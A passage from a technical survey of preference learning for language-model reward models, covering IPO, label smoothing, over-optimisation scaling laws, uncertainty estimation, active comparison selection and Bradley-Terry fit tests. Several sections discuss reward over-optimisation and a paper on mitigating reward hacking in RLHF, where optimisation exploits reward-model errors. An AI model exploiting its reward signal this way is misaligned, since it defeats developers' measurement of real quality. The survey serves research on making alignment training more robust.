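$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO's loss always falls as $h$ increases, but IPO's loss rises once $h$ exceeds the target of $1/(2\beta)$. With two options, an indifferent reference model and a unanimous preference for A, IPO gives A a probability of 0.99 when $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 when $\beta = 10$. DPO gives A a probability of 1 in all three cases.

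IPO has weaknesses of its own. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, a reply from 2023, points out that the data almost never contain enough constraints to determine a unique best model, and concludes that the KL penalty then fails for IPO too. If judges compare A with B but never see C, the loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's but doesn't constrain C's probability. A chatbot that almost always gives C can therefore have the same loss as one that almost never does. Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, and their proof of a unique solution assumes that the judged responses cover everything the reference model might give. The outcome also depends on which responses are used for comparison, since IPO measures a response by its average chance of beating them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence.

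### Label smoothing as imaginary votes

The closest relative of the 1973 prior in this field is label smoothing. Instead of treating a vote for A as certain, the developer counts it as, say, 90 per cent of a vote for A and 10 per cent of a vote for B. With a smoothing rate of $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes

$$-(1 - \varepsilon)\ln\sigma(d) - \varepsilon \ln\sigma(-d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 1 - \varepsilon$. At 10 per cent smoothing, the best gap is therefore finite, at $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

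Now add $\delta$ imaginary votes each way to a single real vote for A. The loss is

$$-(1 + \delta)\ln\sigma(d) - \delta\ln\sigma(-d).$$

With $\delta = 1/8$, the two coefficients are 1.125 and 0.125, exactly 1.25 times the label-smoothing coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, so the two losses have the same optimum. For other smoothing rates $\varepsilon$, setting $q = 1 - \varepsilon$ in Glickman's formula gives the matching $\delta$. The equivalence also holds for a shared network, provided that every pair has exactly one vote, because the factor of 1.25 is then the same for the whole data set.

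It no longer holds when pairs have several votes. Smoothing alters every vote, so ten real votes add ten times as many imaginary votes as one does, whereas a prior adds its imaginary votes only once. The table gives the fitted probability $\sigma(d)$ that A beats B when we look at that pair alone. For IPO we take $d = \beta h$, the conversion DPO uses.

| | A wins 1–0 | A wins 10–0 | A wins 8–2 | A wins 80–20 |
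|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/8 imaginary vote each way | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.793 | 0.799 |
| 10% label smoothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| IPO | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10% random-error term | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With the prior, the estimate approaches the observed share of votes as evidence accumulates. With label smoothing, it stays at 0.74 even if a million judges split 80 to 20. IPO's estimates are even more conservative, but they too depend only on the share of votes, not their number, so 1–0 and 10–0 give the same result. These differences matter little when nearly every pair has a single vote, but a developer who pays for repeated votes on the same pair loses part of their value by smoothing them.

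The method in the last row of the table looks like label smoothing but behaves differently. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person has a 10 per cent chance of answering at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The probability of a vote for A is then $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$. This still rises with $d$, so a single vote for A fits best with an infinite gap, as before. With a split of 8–2, the term makes the estimated gap larger because it attributes some of B's votes to error. Christiano and colleagues had to rely on their weight penalty to keep the scores finite.

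The error term limits the damage from a mistaken click. Suppose the model scores B 6 higher than A and someone votes for A. The ordinary loss scales the update by 0.998, but with the error term the factor is only 0.04.

The two methods also rest on different assumptions about the judges. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) describes label smoothing as a common rule of thumb for handling votes recorded the wrong way round, and distinguishes such votes from cases in which people's preferences are truly uncertain. If we knew that a tenth of the votes had been reversed, the probability of a recorded vote for A would be $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.1\,\sigma(-d)$. That formula still gives an unbeaten response an infinite gap. Label smoothing keeps the gap finite only because, with one vote per pair, it acts as a prior.

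### Did the 1973 paper influence any of this?

Christiano and colleagues credit the Bradley-Terry model for their formula, along with Luce and Shepard's choice rule and the Elo rating system. Rafailov and colleagues also cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, as do Azar and colleagues.

Davidson and Solomon's paper has a different readership. Yan, Whelan, and Mattos and Ramos discuss it in work on rankings and statistical software. The survey by Fang and colleagues cites the 1973 paper for its conjugate priors and its repeated updates towards the posterior mode, but it discusses reward models separately and doesn't trace any of their methods to Davidson and Solomon.

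Azar and colleagues come closest to the problem Davidson and Solomon addressed in 1973, but do not cite their paper. They describe how, when one option wins every comparison, an estimate goes to infinity unless it is constrained. Christiano and colleagues introduce their weight penalty simply as regularisation, and their half-votes for ties record contractors' actual judgements. These methods resemble the 1973 prior because they address the same weakness in maximum likelihood, and there is no evidence in the papers that they were borrowed from it.

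## Measuring uncertainty in a learned reward and choosing the next comparison

A reward model gives each response one score, without showing whether its training data contained anything similar. This is a bigger problem when training a chatbot than when ranking a list, because training favors high-scoring responses, and a score can be high either because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it. With a posterior over scores, a developer could tell well-supported scores from guesses and decide which pair to show a judge next, a question that Davidson and Solomon left open.

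### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That score averages 2.5, but the answer's true quality averages only 1.25. The best of 27 leaderboard versions looks too good for the same reason. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If $r$ is the true quality, $e$ the error and $\hat r$ the score, and the means are zero, then

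$$E[r \mid \hat r] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}\,\hat r.$$

This is also the posterior mean for someone whose prior is the true distribution of quality. So posterior means, unlike maximum likelihood scores, already include the correction if the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right.

With errors of this kind, the chosen answer still improves as the developer generates more answers, but by less than the scores suggest. A few large errors can make it worse instead. Suppose one answer in a thousand is gibberish with a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it at 6 and scores everything else correctly. The highest-scoring of 4 answers then has an average true quality of 1.0, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.0. With 1,000 answers the average falls to −0.7, because 63 per cent of sets that size contain gibberish.

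### Measuring over-optimisation

Gains followed by a decline are known as over-optimisation. To measure it, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could buy, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the gold model's score.

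They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ moves away from the original chatbot by a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $D$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$\text{best-of-}n: \; D(c_1 - c_2 D), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}: \; D(c_1 - c_2 \ln D).$$

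The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $D = c_1/(2c_2)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. This result may depend on the settings used.

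Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to results from such methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

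Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons and $\phi$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in quality is then at most

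$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2\phi M)\}}.$$

The $K$ term limits how far any method can move quality within a given divergence. For best-of-1,000, $K$ is 5.9 and the limit is $3.4s$, close to the $3.2s$ that a perfect judge of quality would achieve. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2\phi M$ are relevant, and the best of $n$ normal draws is at most about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average.

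A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The benefit of more data also grows slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 17 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Their theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so a vote on one answer gives no information about similar ones. Reward models depend on that kind of information, so the good fit is more persuasive than the theory. However, the experiments used a reward model instead of people to judge the answers.

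### Gaussian processes, sampled weights and ensembles

To find out which scores to trust, a developer needs a distribution over reward functions instead of a single function. A Gaussian process, which Chu and Ghahramani applied to preferences in 2005, gives the scores of all responses a joint normal prior, with high correlations between similar responses. This extends the correlated prior for two nearly identical responses to every possible response. The uncertainty remains large for responses unlike any that judges have seen. The standard calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every judged response, or about 100 billion entries for the 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF.

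In 2020, Brown and co-authors used a method that needs less computation. They sampled only the weights of a network's last layer and kept the rest fixed, using the same kind of Monte Carlo method that samples worths for a finite list. Each draw is a complete reward function, so the spread of a score across draws shows how uncertain it is.

The most common approach for language models is an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes a version that works as follows:

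1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. The developer trains several small networks, or heads, to compute a score from the embedding, each from different random starting weights.
3. The average of the heads' scores is the reward $r$, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty $u$.
4. The developer optimises the lower bound $r - ku$ instead of $r$, where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.

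Suppose five heads score an ordinary answer about bread at 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, and a very odd answer at 4.0, 0.5, 3.5, 1.0 and 3.0. The odd answer has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0, but its standard deviation is 1.56 against 0.16. With $k = 1$, the lower bound is 0.84 for the odd answer and 1.84 for the ordinary one, so the developer keeps the ordinary answer.

The heads must also share a zero point. Suppose one head scores two answers at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 7 and 6. Both heads give the same preference probability, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is 3.5. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on score differences. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero, and describes this as a crucial step that is often overlooked.

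An ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior. Its spread comes from random starting weights, and sometimes from different samples of the data, so it need not match the uncertainty that a prior and the votes would imply. If the judges in the training data favoured long answers, all five heads may overrate length by the same amount. They would then agree closely on a wrong score, and the penalty would not correct it.

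### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation uses one trained model and estimates the uncertainty in its weights from the curvature of the posterior at its peak. We can calculate it for the small reward model from the previous section, which scored an answer as $a$ times its number of causes plus $b$ times its length in hundreds of words. We give $a$ and $b$ independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As before, a judge prefers a 100-word answer with three causes to a 400-word answer with one, so the feature differences are $v = (2, -3)$.

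1. Find the posterior mode, which is $a = 0.28$ and $b = -0.42$. The gap between the two scores is 1.82, so the model gives the judge's choice a probability of $p = 0.86$.
2. Find the curvature. The second derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$, here 0.12. For the two weights, the curvature is the matrix
$$H = I + p(1-p)\,vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.48 & -0.72 \\ -0.72 & 2.08 \end{pmatrix},$$
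where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the prior. With more votes, each would add its own term.
3. Invert $H$ to get the approximate posterior covariance of the weights.
4. For two answers whose features differ by $x$, the variance of the gap between their scores is $x^\top H^{-1} x$.

For the pair that the judge saw, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 3.61 under the prior to 2.25. For a pair in which one answer has three more causes and 200 more words than the other, the predicted gap is zero and its standard deviation is still 3.61, because the vote gave no evidence about that combination of differences in causes and length.

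A large network has too many weights for this calculation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it only to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the network fixed. After training the reward model as usual, the developer replaces the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights, so the gradient of the score takes the place of $x$. This gives each response's score a normal distribution centred on the trained model's score, from which the developer subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty.

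### Which method measures uncertainty best

*RewardUQ* compares an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of adapters, a Bayesian last layer with the Laplace approximation, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied scores. The researchers tuned the methods on about 62,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They repeated the training on sets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They called a prediction confident when the two responses' score intervals did not overlap. Their main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

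The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads leave the language model fixed, and they did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. Without that training, dropout and the ensemble of adapters did better.

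The Bayesian last layer in this test also omits the factor $p(1-p)$ from the curvature, to avoid recalculating it after every update. In the bread example, this would reduce the standard deviation for the judged pair from 2.25 to 0.96. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most a quarter, omitting it overstates the information in every vote at least fourfold. A larger $k$ can offset the average overstatement but not its variation from vote to vote. *RewardUQ* did not use the methods in reinforcement learning, so its results don't show which of them best prevents over-optimisation.

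### A reward model with non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a prior to discourage the reward model from relying on superficial features. Their model scores a response from hidden factors, each with a strength in that response and a weight shared by all responses. Neither can be negative, and gamma priors push most strengths and weights towards zero. Because the exact posterior is intractable, they use variational inference, which picks the best approximation from a family of simpler distributions by balancing fit to the votes against distance from the prior.

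With 40,000 training pairs, the method raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.8 to 74.2 per cent for one small base model and from 74.5 to 77.2 for a newer one. For the older model, an ordinary ensemble reached 69.9 and label smoothing 68.5. On a test in which the worse answers are longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But a strong reward model with eight billion parameters improved only from 93.1 to 93.6 on RewardBench.

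The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to judge. Duan and colleagues trained two chatbots and report average improvements of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight tests, but their individual test results average only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5 points comes from two tests, one of trivia and one of reading comprehension. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained chatbot to the original in 51 per cent of cases, with 18 per cent ties. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian reward model, because a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model might also have beaten the original.

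### Imaginary counts in a 2026 reward model

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that takes example judgements as input along with each new pair of responses. A user can change the model's standards by changing the examples, without retraining. For each pair, the model outputs a beta distribution, with a mean and a concentration, for the probability that one response wins.

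The training loss includes a pull towards a prior Beta$(\alpha_0, \beta_0)$, with strength $\kappa$. Hong and colleagues prove that the best-fitting distribution for a pair with one observed vote is

$$\text{Beta}\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{1}{\kappa},\ \beta_0\right).$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is the ordinary posterior after one win, as in Davidson and Solomon's multi-binomial model. Its mean is 2/3 under a flat prior. The vote counts more than once when $\kappa$ is smaller. At $\kappa = 0.1$, it counts ten times and the mean rises to 11/12, or 0.92. The estimate always stays below 1. Hong and colleagues mention Chen and Smith's Dirichlet prior and Whelan's paper in their review of earlier Bayesian versions of the model, but not Davidson and Solomon's 1973 paper.

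They also divide $\kappa$ by the number of examples. If $\kappa$ starts at 0.1 and there are 16 examples, the single vote counts 160 times and the mean is 0.994. This concentration does not correspond to 160 real votes on the pair, because the examples are about other pairs.

On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2 without any examples, so the benefit is flexibility more than accuracy. A separate test checked whether the new model's choices shifted in proportion to the share of examples the researchers reversed. With 16 examples, the average error was 0.27 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same examples, 0.25 for the new model without the pull towards the prior, and 0.13 or 0.14 with it, so most of the improvement came from the prior.

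When the method supplied the reward for training a small model in mathematics, the model reached 53.8 per cent accuracy on a standard test with $\kappa$ starting at 0.1, but only 50.2 per cent with $\kappa$ starting at 0.5. Training with the ordinary reward model gave 51.4 per cent, and training with rewards based on checking answers directly gave 50.4 per cent. The method balanced helpfulness against safety consistently better with Qwen3-4B as the base model than with Llama-3.2-3B.

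### The design question from 1973

Many developers buy comparisons without considering which ones would be most useful. Davidson and Solomon ended their 1972 text with the problem of choosing comparisons, and suggested two ways to state it but solved neither. The experimenter could fix the total number of comparisons and divide them among the pairs so that the posterior tends to be tight, or assign a cost to each judgement and minimise the total cost plus the expected loss from the final decision.

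To compare pairs, we need to measure the information in one vote. Suppose $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p$, and consider the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap between their log-worths. The slope is $1-p$ if $i$ wins and $-p$ if $i$ loses, so it averages zero. Its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information, and it equals the curvature in the Laplace approximation. After $n$ votes on one pair alone, the standard error of the gap is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. In the running example with one imaginary win each way per pair, B beats C with probability 0.63, so the information per vote on that pair is 0.23. A beats C with probability 0.87, so the information per vote is 0.11. The experimenter therefore needs about twice as many votes to estimate the gap between A and C as precisely as the gap between B and C.

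But $p(1-p)$ doesn't reflect how much she already knows. Suppose judges have split 50,000 to 50,000 on one pair of answers. In a second pair, she knows that one answer wins 90 per cent of the time but has no idea which. For both pairs, her probability for the next vote is 0.5, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. She would learn almost nothing from another vote on the first pair, but a lot from a vote on the second.

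### Expected reduction in uncertainty

A better measure is how much the next vote should reduce the entropy of the posterior, where entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. For a single vote, $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. If $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over the posterior, the expected reduction is

$$H(\pi \mid \text{data}) - E_y\bigl[H(\pi \mid \text{data}, y)\bigr] = h(\bar p) - E\bigl[h(p)\bigr],$$

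where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over worths and $y$ is the result of the next vote. The term $h(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty about that vote. We subtract $E[h(p)]$, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the worths. For the two answers that judges have compared 100,000 times, both terms are about 0.69 and the difference is almost zero. For the lopsided pair, it is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37.

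If the posterior for the gap is roughly normal with variance $V$, the expected reduction is about $\tfrac12\ln[1 + p(1-p)V]$. The table applies this to the running example, using the curvature at the mode to approximate $V$:

| | Probability at the mode | $p(1-p)$ | Variance of the gap | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| A over C | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.043 |
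| B over C | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.061 |

B against C is still the best pair to ask about, but it is now only 1.4 times as useful as A against C instead of twice as useful. The gap between A and C is more uncertain, so each unit of information about it is more valuable.

Suppose an experimenter only wants to choose the better of two items, whose combined record is 5–1. One more vote would reduce her uncertainty, but even if the leading item lost, the record would be 5–2 and her choice would stay the same. The other item would need five wins in a row to overtake it. If she pays for each vote and looks only one vote ahead, she should stop. If she looks further ahead, she should compare the price of several votes with the chance that they reverse her choice.

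### Why close pairs are not always best for a reward model

When each item has its own worth, the most informative votes are on evenly matched pairs, other things being equal. A reward model computes scores from features, and then the size of the difference in features matters too. Suppose the score is just $a$ times the number of causes, and two answers differ by $x$ causes. The gap is $ax$, and the information about $a$ is

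$$p(1-p)\,x^2, \qquad p = \sigma(ax).$$

At $x = 0$ the answers have equal scores and the vote provides no information about $a$. The vote is most informative at $ax = 2.4$, where $p = 0.92$. If $a$ is 0.4, answers that differ by six causes are about eleven times as informative as answers that differ by one. This calculation assumes that every extra cause is worth the same, but it shows that a developer should not simply look for pairs on which her reward model is undecided.

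*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Two established selection rules successfully selected high-quality responses, but both responses in a pair were often about equally good. Models trained on these pairs did worse than models trained on randomly chosen pairs. Rules that favored a large difference in quality did better, which the paper attributes to less noise in the votes on such pairs.

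Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two properties that make comparisons useful. One is the margin, the gap between true scores. When it is large, moderate errors in the scores don't change the order. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. For a finite list, connectivity reduces to a measure closely related to the spectral gap, which was low for the tennis data. For a linear reward model, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the features, so it is low if the comparisons hardly test some direction, such as the trade-off between causes and length in the bread example.

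They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested all four versions on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labelled by another reward model:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than two data sets with larger ones, probably because those two emphasize safety more, whereas the UltraFeedback test covers a broader range of requests. The UltraFeedback training set also has an advantage because it comes from the same source as the test. Four data sets are too few to separate these effects. In a simulation with known true scores, choosing responses to increase connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large. Developers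 do not know the true scores in practice, and Pukdee and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure or increase the margins directly.

### Trials against random choice

Researchers have long selected comparisons by their uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues did this for video clips in 2017, Melo and co-authors applied it to language models in 2024 with an ensemble of small heads, and Shen, Sun and Ton published further work on it in 2025. Any such method should at least beat choosing pairs at random, which requires no extra computation.

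*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection for several ways of measuring uncertainty, with mixed results. Active selection gave clearly better predictions with an ensemble, the Laplace approximation and a Monte Carlo sampler, but not with dropout. With the paper's own method, it only matched random selection. The benefit therefore depends on how well the method measures uncertainty.

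Researchers also judge success in different ways. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests whether the trained reward model picks a better answer from sets of eight, and repeats the experiment on 50 random splits of the data. This test is closer to how a developer would use the model than measuring accuracy on held-out pairs. But two other reward models score the chosen answers, so the test cannot reveal errors that all three share.

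*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in direct preference optimisation, using comparisons of the chatbot's own responses collected during training. The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters, and AI judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over random sampling, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current chatbot's responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

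Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using the weak judge. Random selection lowered accuracy on standard tests by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, while active selection lowered it by 0.4 points. Random selection sometimes caused training to collapse, and active selection prevented this. The benefit was much smaller for the two other models in that experiment.

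Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their trial does not show that other kinds of active selection are useless. Unlike the $p(1-p)$ rule, theirs chose the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. *CoAct* (2026) describes a similar two-stage rule but selects the pairs on which the model is least certain, which is almost the opposite.

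Its costs are also specific to AI judges, whose labels are cheap. Davidson and Solomon's second suggestion assigns a cost to every judgement, and a developer can add the cost of computing to the same total. If a paid expert needed ten minutes for each comparison, a rule that saved a tenth of the votes could justify a lot of computing, though Oh and colleagues found no such saving with the rule they tested.

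## Checking whether one scale fits the judgements

Every method so far assumes that the items lie on one scale. More votes, better-chosen pairs and a sensible prior make the estimated worths more precise, but they don't show whether the Bradley-Terry formula fits the judges' choices. It can fit badly if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, if groups of judges have different preferences, or if some people click without reading.

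### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. To match this, A's worth would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, so no set of worths can work. The odds lead to the same conclusion. Under the model, multiplying them around the loop always gives

$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\cdot\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_C}\cdot\frac{\pi_C}{\pi_A} = 1,$$

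but here the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Maximum likelihood still produces estimates. Each item has won half of its comparisons, so the fitted worths are equal and each item has a fitted probability of 0.5 of beating any other. An analyst who looks only at the worths would conclude that judges have no preferences, when they have a clear one in every pair.

Raheja and Pochhi explain that cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, judges might choose the more accurate of two answers when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the shorter one otherwise. Suppose A is the shortest and least accurate answer, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is in between. A beats B and B beats C on length, but C beats A on accuracy.

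Chance alone can produce a cycle in the votes, so a cycle doesn't prove that preferences are circular. With one vote on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model produces a cycle 11 per cent of the time when the worths are 9, 3 and 1, and 25 per cent of the time when they are equal. Under the model, though, both directions of the cycle are equally likely. With worths of 9, 3 and 1, the probability of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, which equals the probability of the reverse, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90. The ratio of the two probabilities is the product of odds above, which is always 1 under the model. In the two-to-one cycle, one direction is eight times as likely as the other. An experimenter who repeats the same three comparisons often enough can therefore tell a real cycle from a chance one.

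AI judges can state a probability for each pair instead of casting a vote, so a cycle in those probabilities does not come from sampling error. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, measure the share of all triples of items that form a cycle. They first average each pair's probability over both orders of presentation to remove the judge's position bias. They found that cycles occur in practice and limit how well the probabilities can rank texts. Judges with many three-item cycles also had many four-item ones.

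### Comparing observed and fitted frequencies

A more general check compares how often each item won with how often the fitted model predicts it would win. The table shows this comparison for the original bread votes and for the other set of results, which has the same scores and fitted worths.

| | Fitted | First results | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.805 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.805 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
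| C over A | 0.055 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Each of the first results around the loop is 0.055 below its fitted value, and each of the others is 0.195 above. The differences within each set are equal because the fit matches each item's total wins, so an item with more wins than fitted against one opponent must have equally fewer against the other. With three items and equal numbers of comparisons per pair, any misfit is therefore a cycle.

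Pearson's chi-square statistic combines the differences into one number by summing $n(\hat p - p)^2/[p(1-p)]$ over the pairs, where $n$ is the number of votes on a pair, $\hat p$ the observed frequency and $p$ the fitted probability. The statistic is 0.39 for the first set of results and 4.84 for the second. If the model were true, then with many votes the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the second set seems inconsistent with the model.

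However, four votes per pair are too few for that rule. We can do an exact calculation instead, because once we know the scores, the chance of each set of results doesn't depend on the worths. Only these two sets give scores of 7, 4 and 1. Judges can produce the first in 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 ways and the second in 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 ways. Given these scores, the second set turns up one time in five if the model is true, so it is no reason to reject the model.

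The check becomes stricter as items are added. If judges compare every pair among $t$ items, the frequencies can depart from the model in $(t-1)(t-2)/2$ independent ways, which is one for three items and 4,851 for a hundred. But misfit can be detected only where the compared pairs form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. If judges never compare A with C, some set of worths reproduces the other two frequencies exactly, whatever their values between 0 and 1. When each response in a reward model's training set appears in only one pair, there are no loops, so the votes can be used to test the Bradley-Terry formula only in combination with the function that links the responses.

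### A test on chatbot votes

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for any model in which the probability depends on the difference between two scores through a known curve. This includes both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V. For the Bradley-Terry model it works as follows:

1. Split the votes on each pair into two halves and fit the model to the first half.
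2. For each pair, let $f$ be the fitted probability that $i$ wins, and suppose $i$ won $z$ of the $m$ votes in the second half. Calculate
$$\frac{z(z-1)}{m(m-1)} - 2f\,\frac{z}{m} + f^2.$$
3. Add up the results over all pairs.
4. Simulate votes from Bradley-Terry models with random worths and repeat the first three steps many times. Reject the model if the real total is higher than 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

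The expression in step 2 estimates the squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities. If $f$ is 0.8 and $i$ won six votes out of ten, the raw squared difference is 0.04, but the estimate is only 0.013, because the share of ten votes that $i$ wins would vary around 0.8 by chance even if the model were right.

If judges compare every pair among $n$ items $k$ times, the smallest typical error in the pair probabilities that a test can reliably detect is of the order of $1/\sqrt{nk}$. For 20 items and 100 comparisons per pair, this is about 0.02, up to a constant factor.

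Makur and Singh used public votes from the chatbot leaderboard, starting with the five chatbots that had the most votes and working up to 21. They repeated the random split many times for each group. With the smaller groups, about 10 per cent of the splits exceeded the threshold, close to the 5 per cent expected if the statistical model were true. With 21 chatbots, about 60 per cent did. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's did not reduce the misfit. They suggest ranking chatbots in groups of about nine.

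This is good evidence that something is wrong with the fit for 21 models, but it doesn't show that voters' preferences are circular. Makur and Singh kept "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, and neither of the fitted models has a term for order. A bias towards the answer on the left could therefore cause a rejection even if preferences lay on a single scale. The larger number of pairs in the test may also explain part of the increase.

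Fang and colleagues cite this work as a way of checking strong stochastic transitivity, but the test is stricter than that condition. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each 75 per cent of the time, the preferences would be strongly transitive and the ranking A, B, C would be correct, but with enough votes the test would still reject the model.

### Models that allow cycles

Davidson and Solomon's multi-binomial model can represent any cycle, but it needs many votes on every pair. Fang and colleagues describe methods that fall between this model and a single scale. These methods assume that the table of pair probabilities has some simpler structure and use that structure to fill in the missing entries.

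General preference models follow this approach by giving each item several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, item $i$ has two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$x_i y_j - x_j y_i.$$

If every $y$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $x_i - x_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If we instead place three items at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.89, it gives odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Because the model allows such cycles, it no longer gives each item a single score that we could sort by or maximise.

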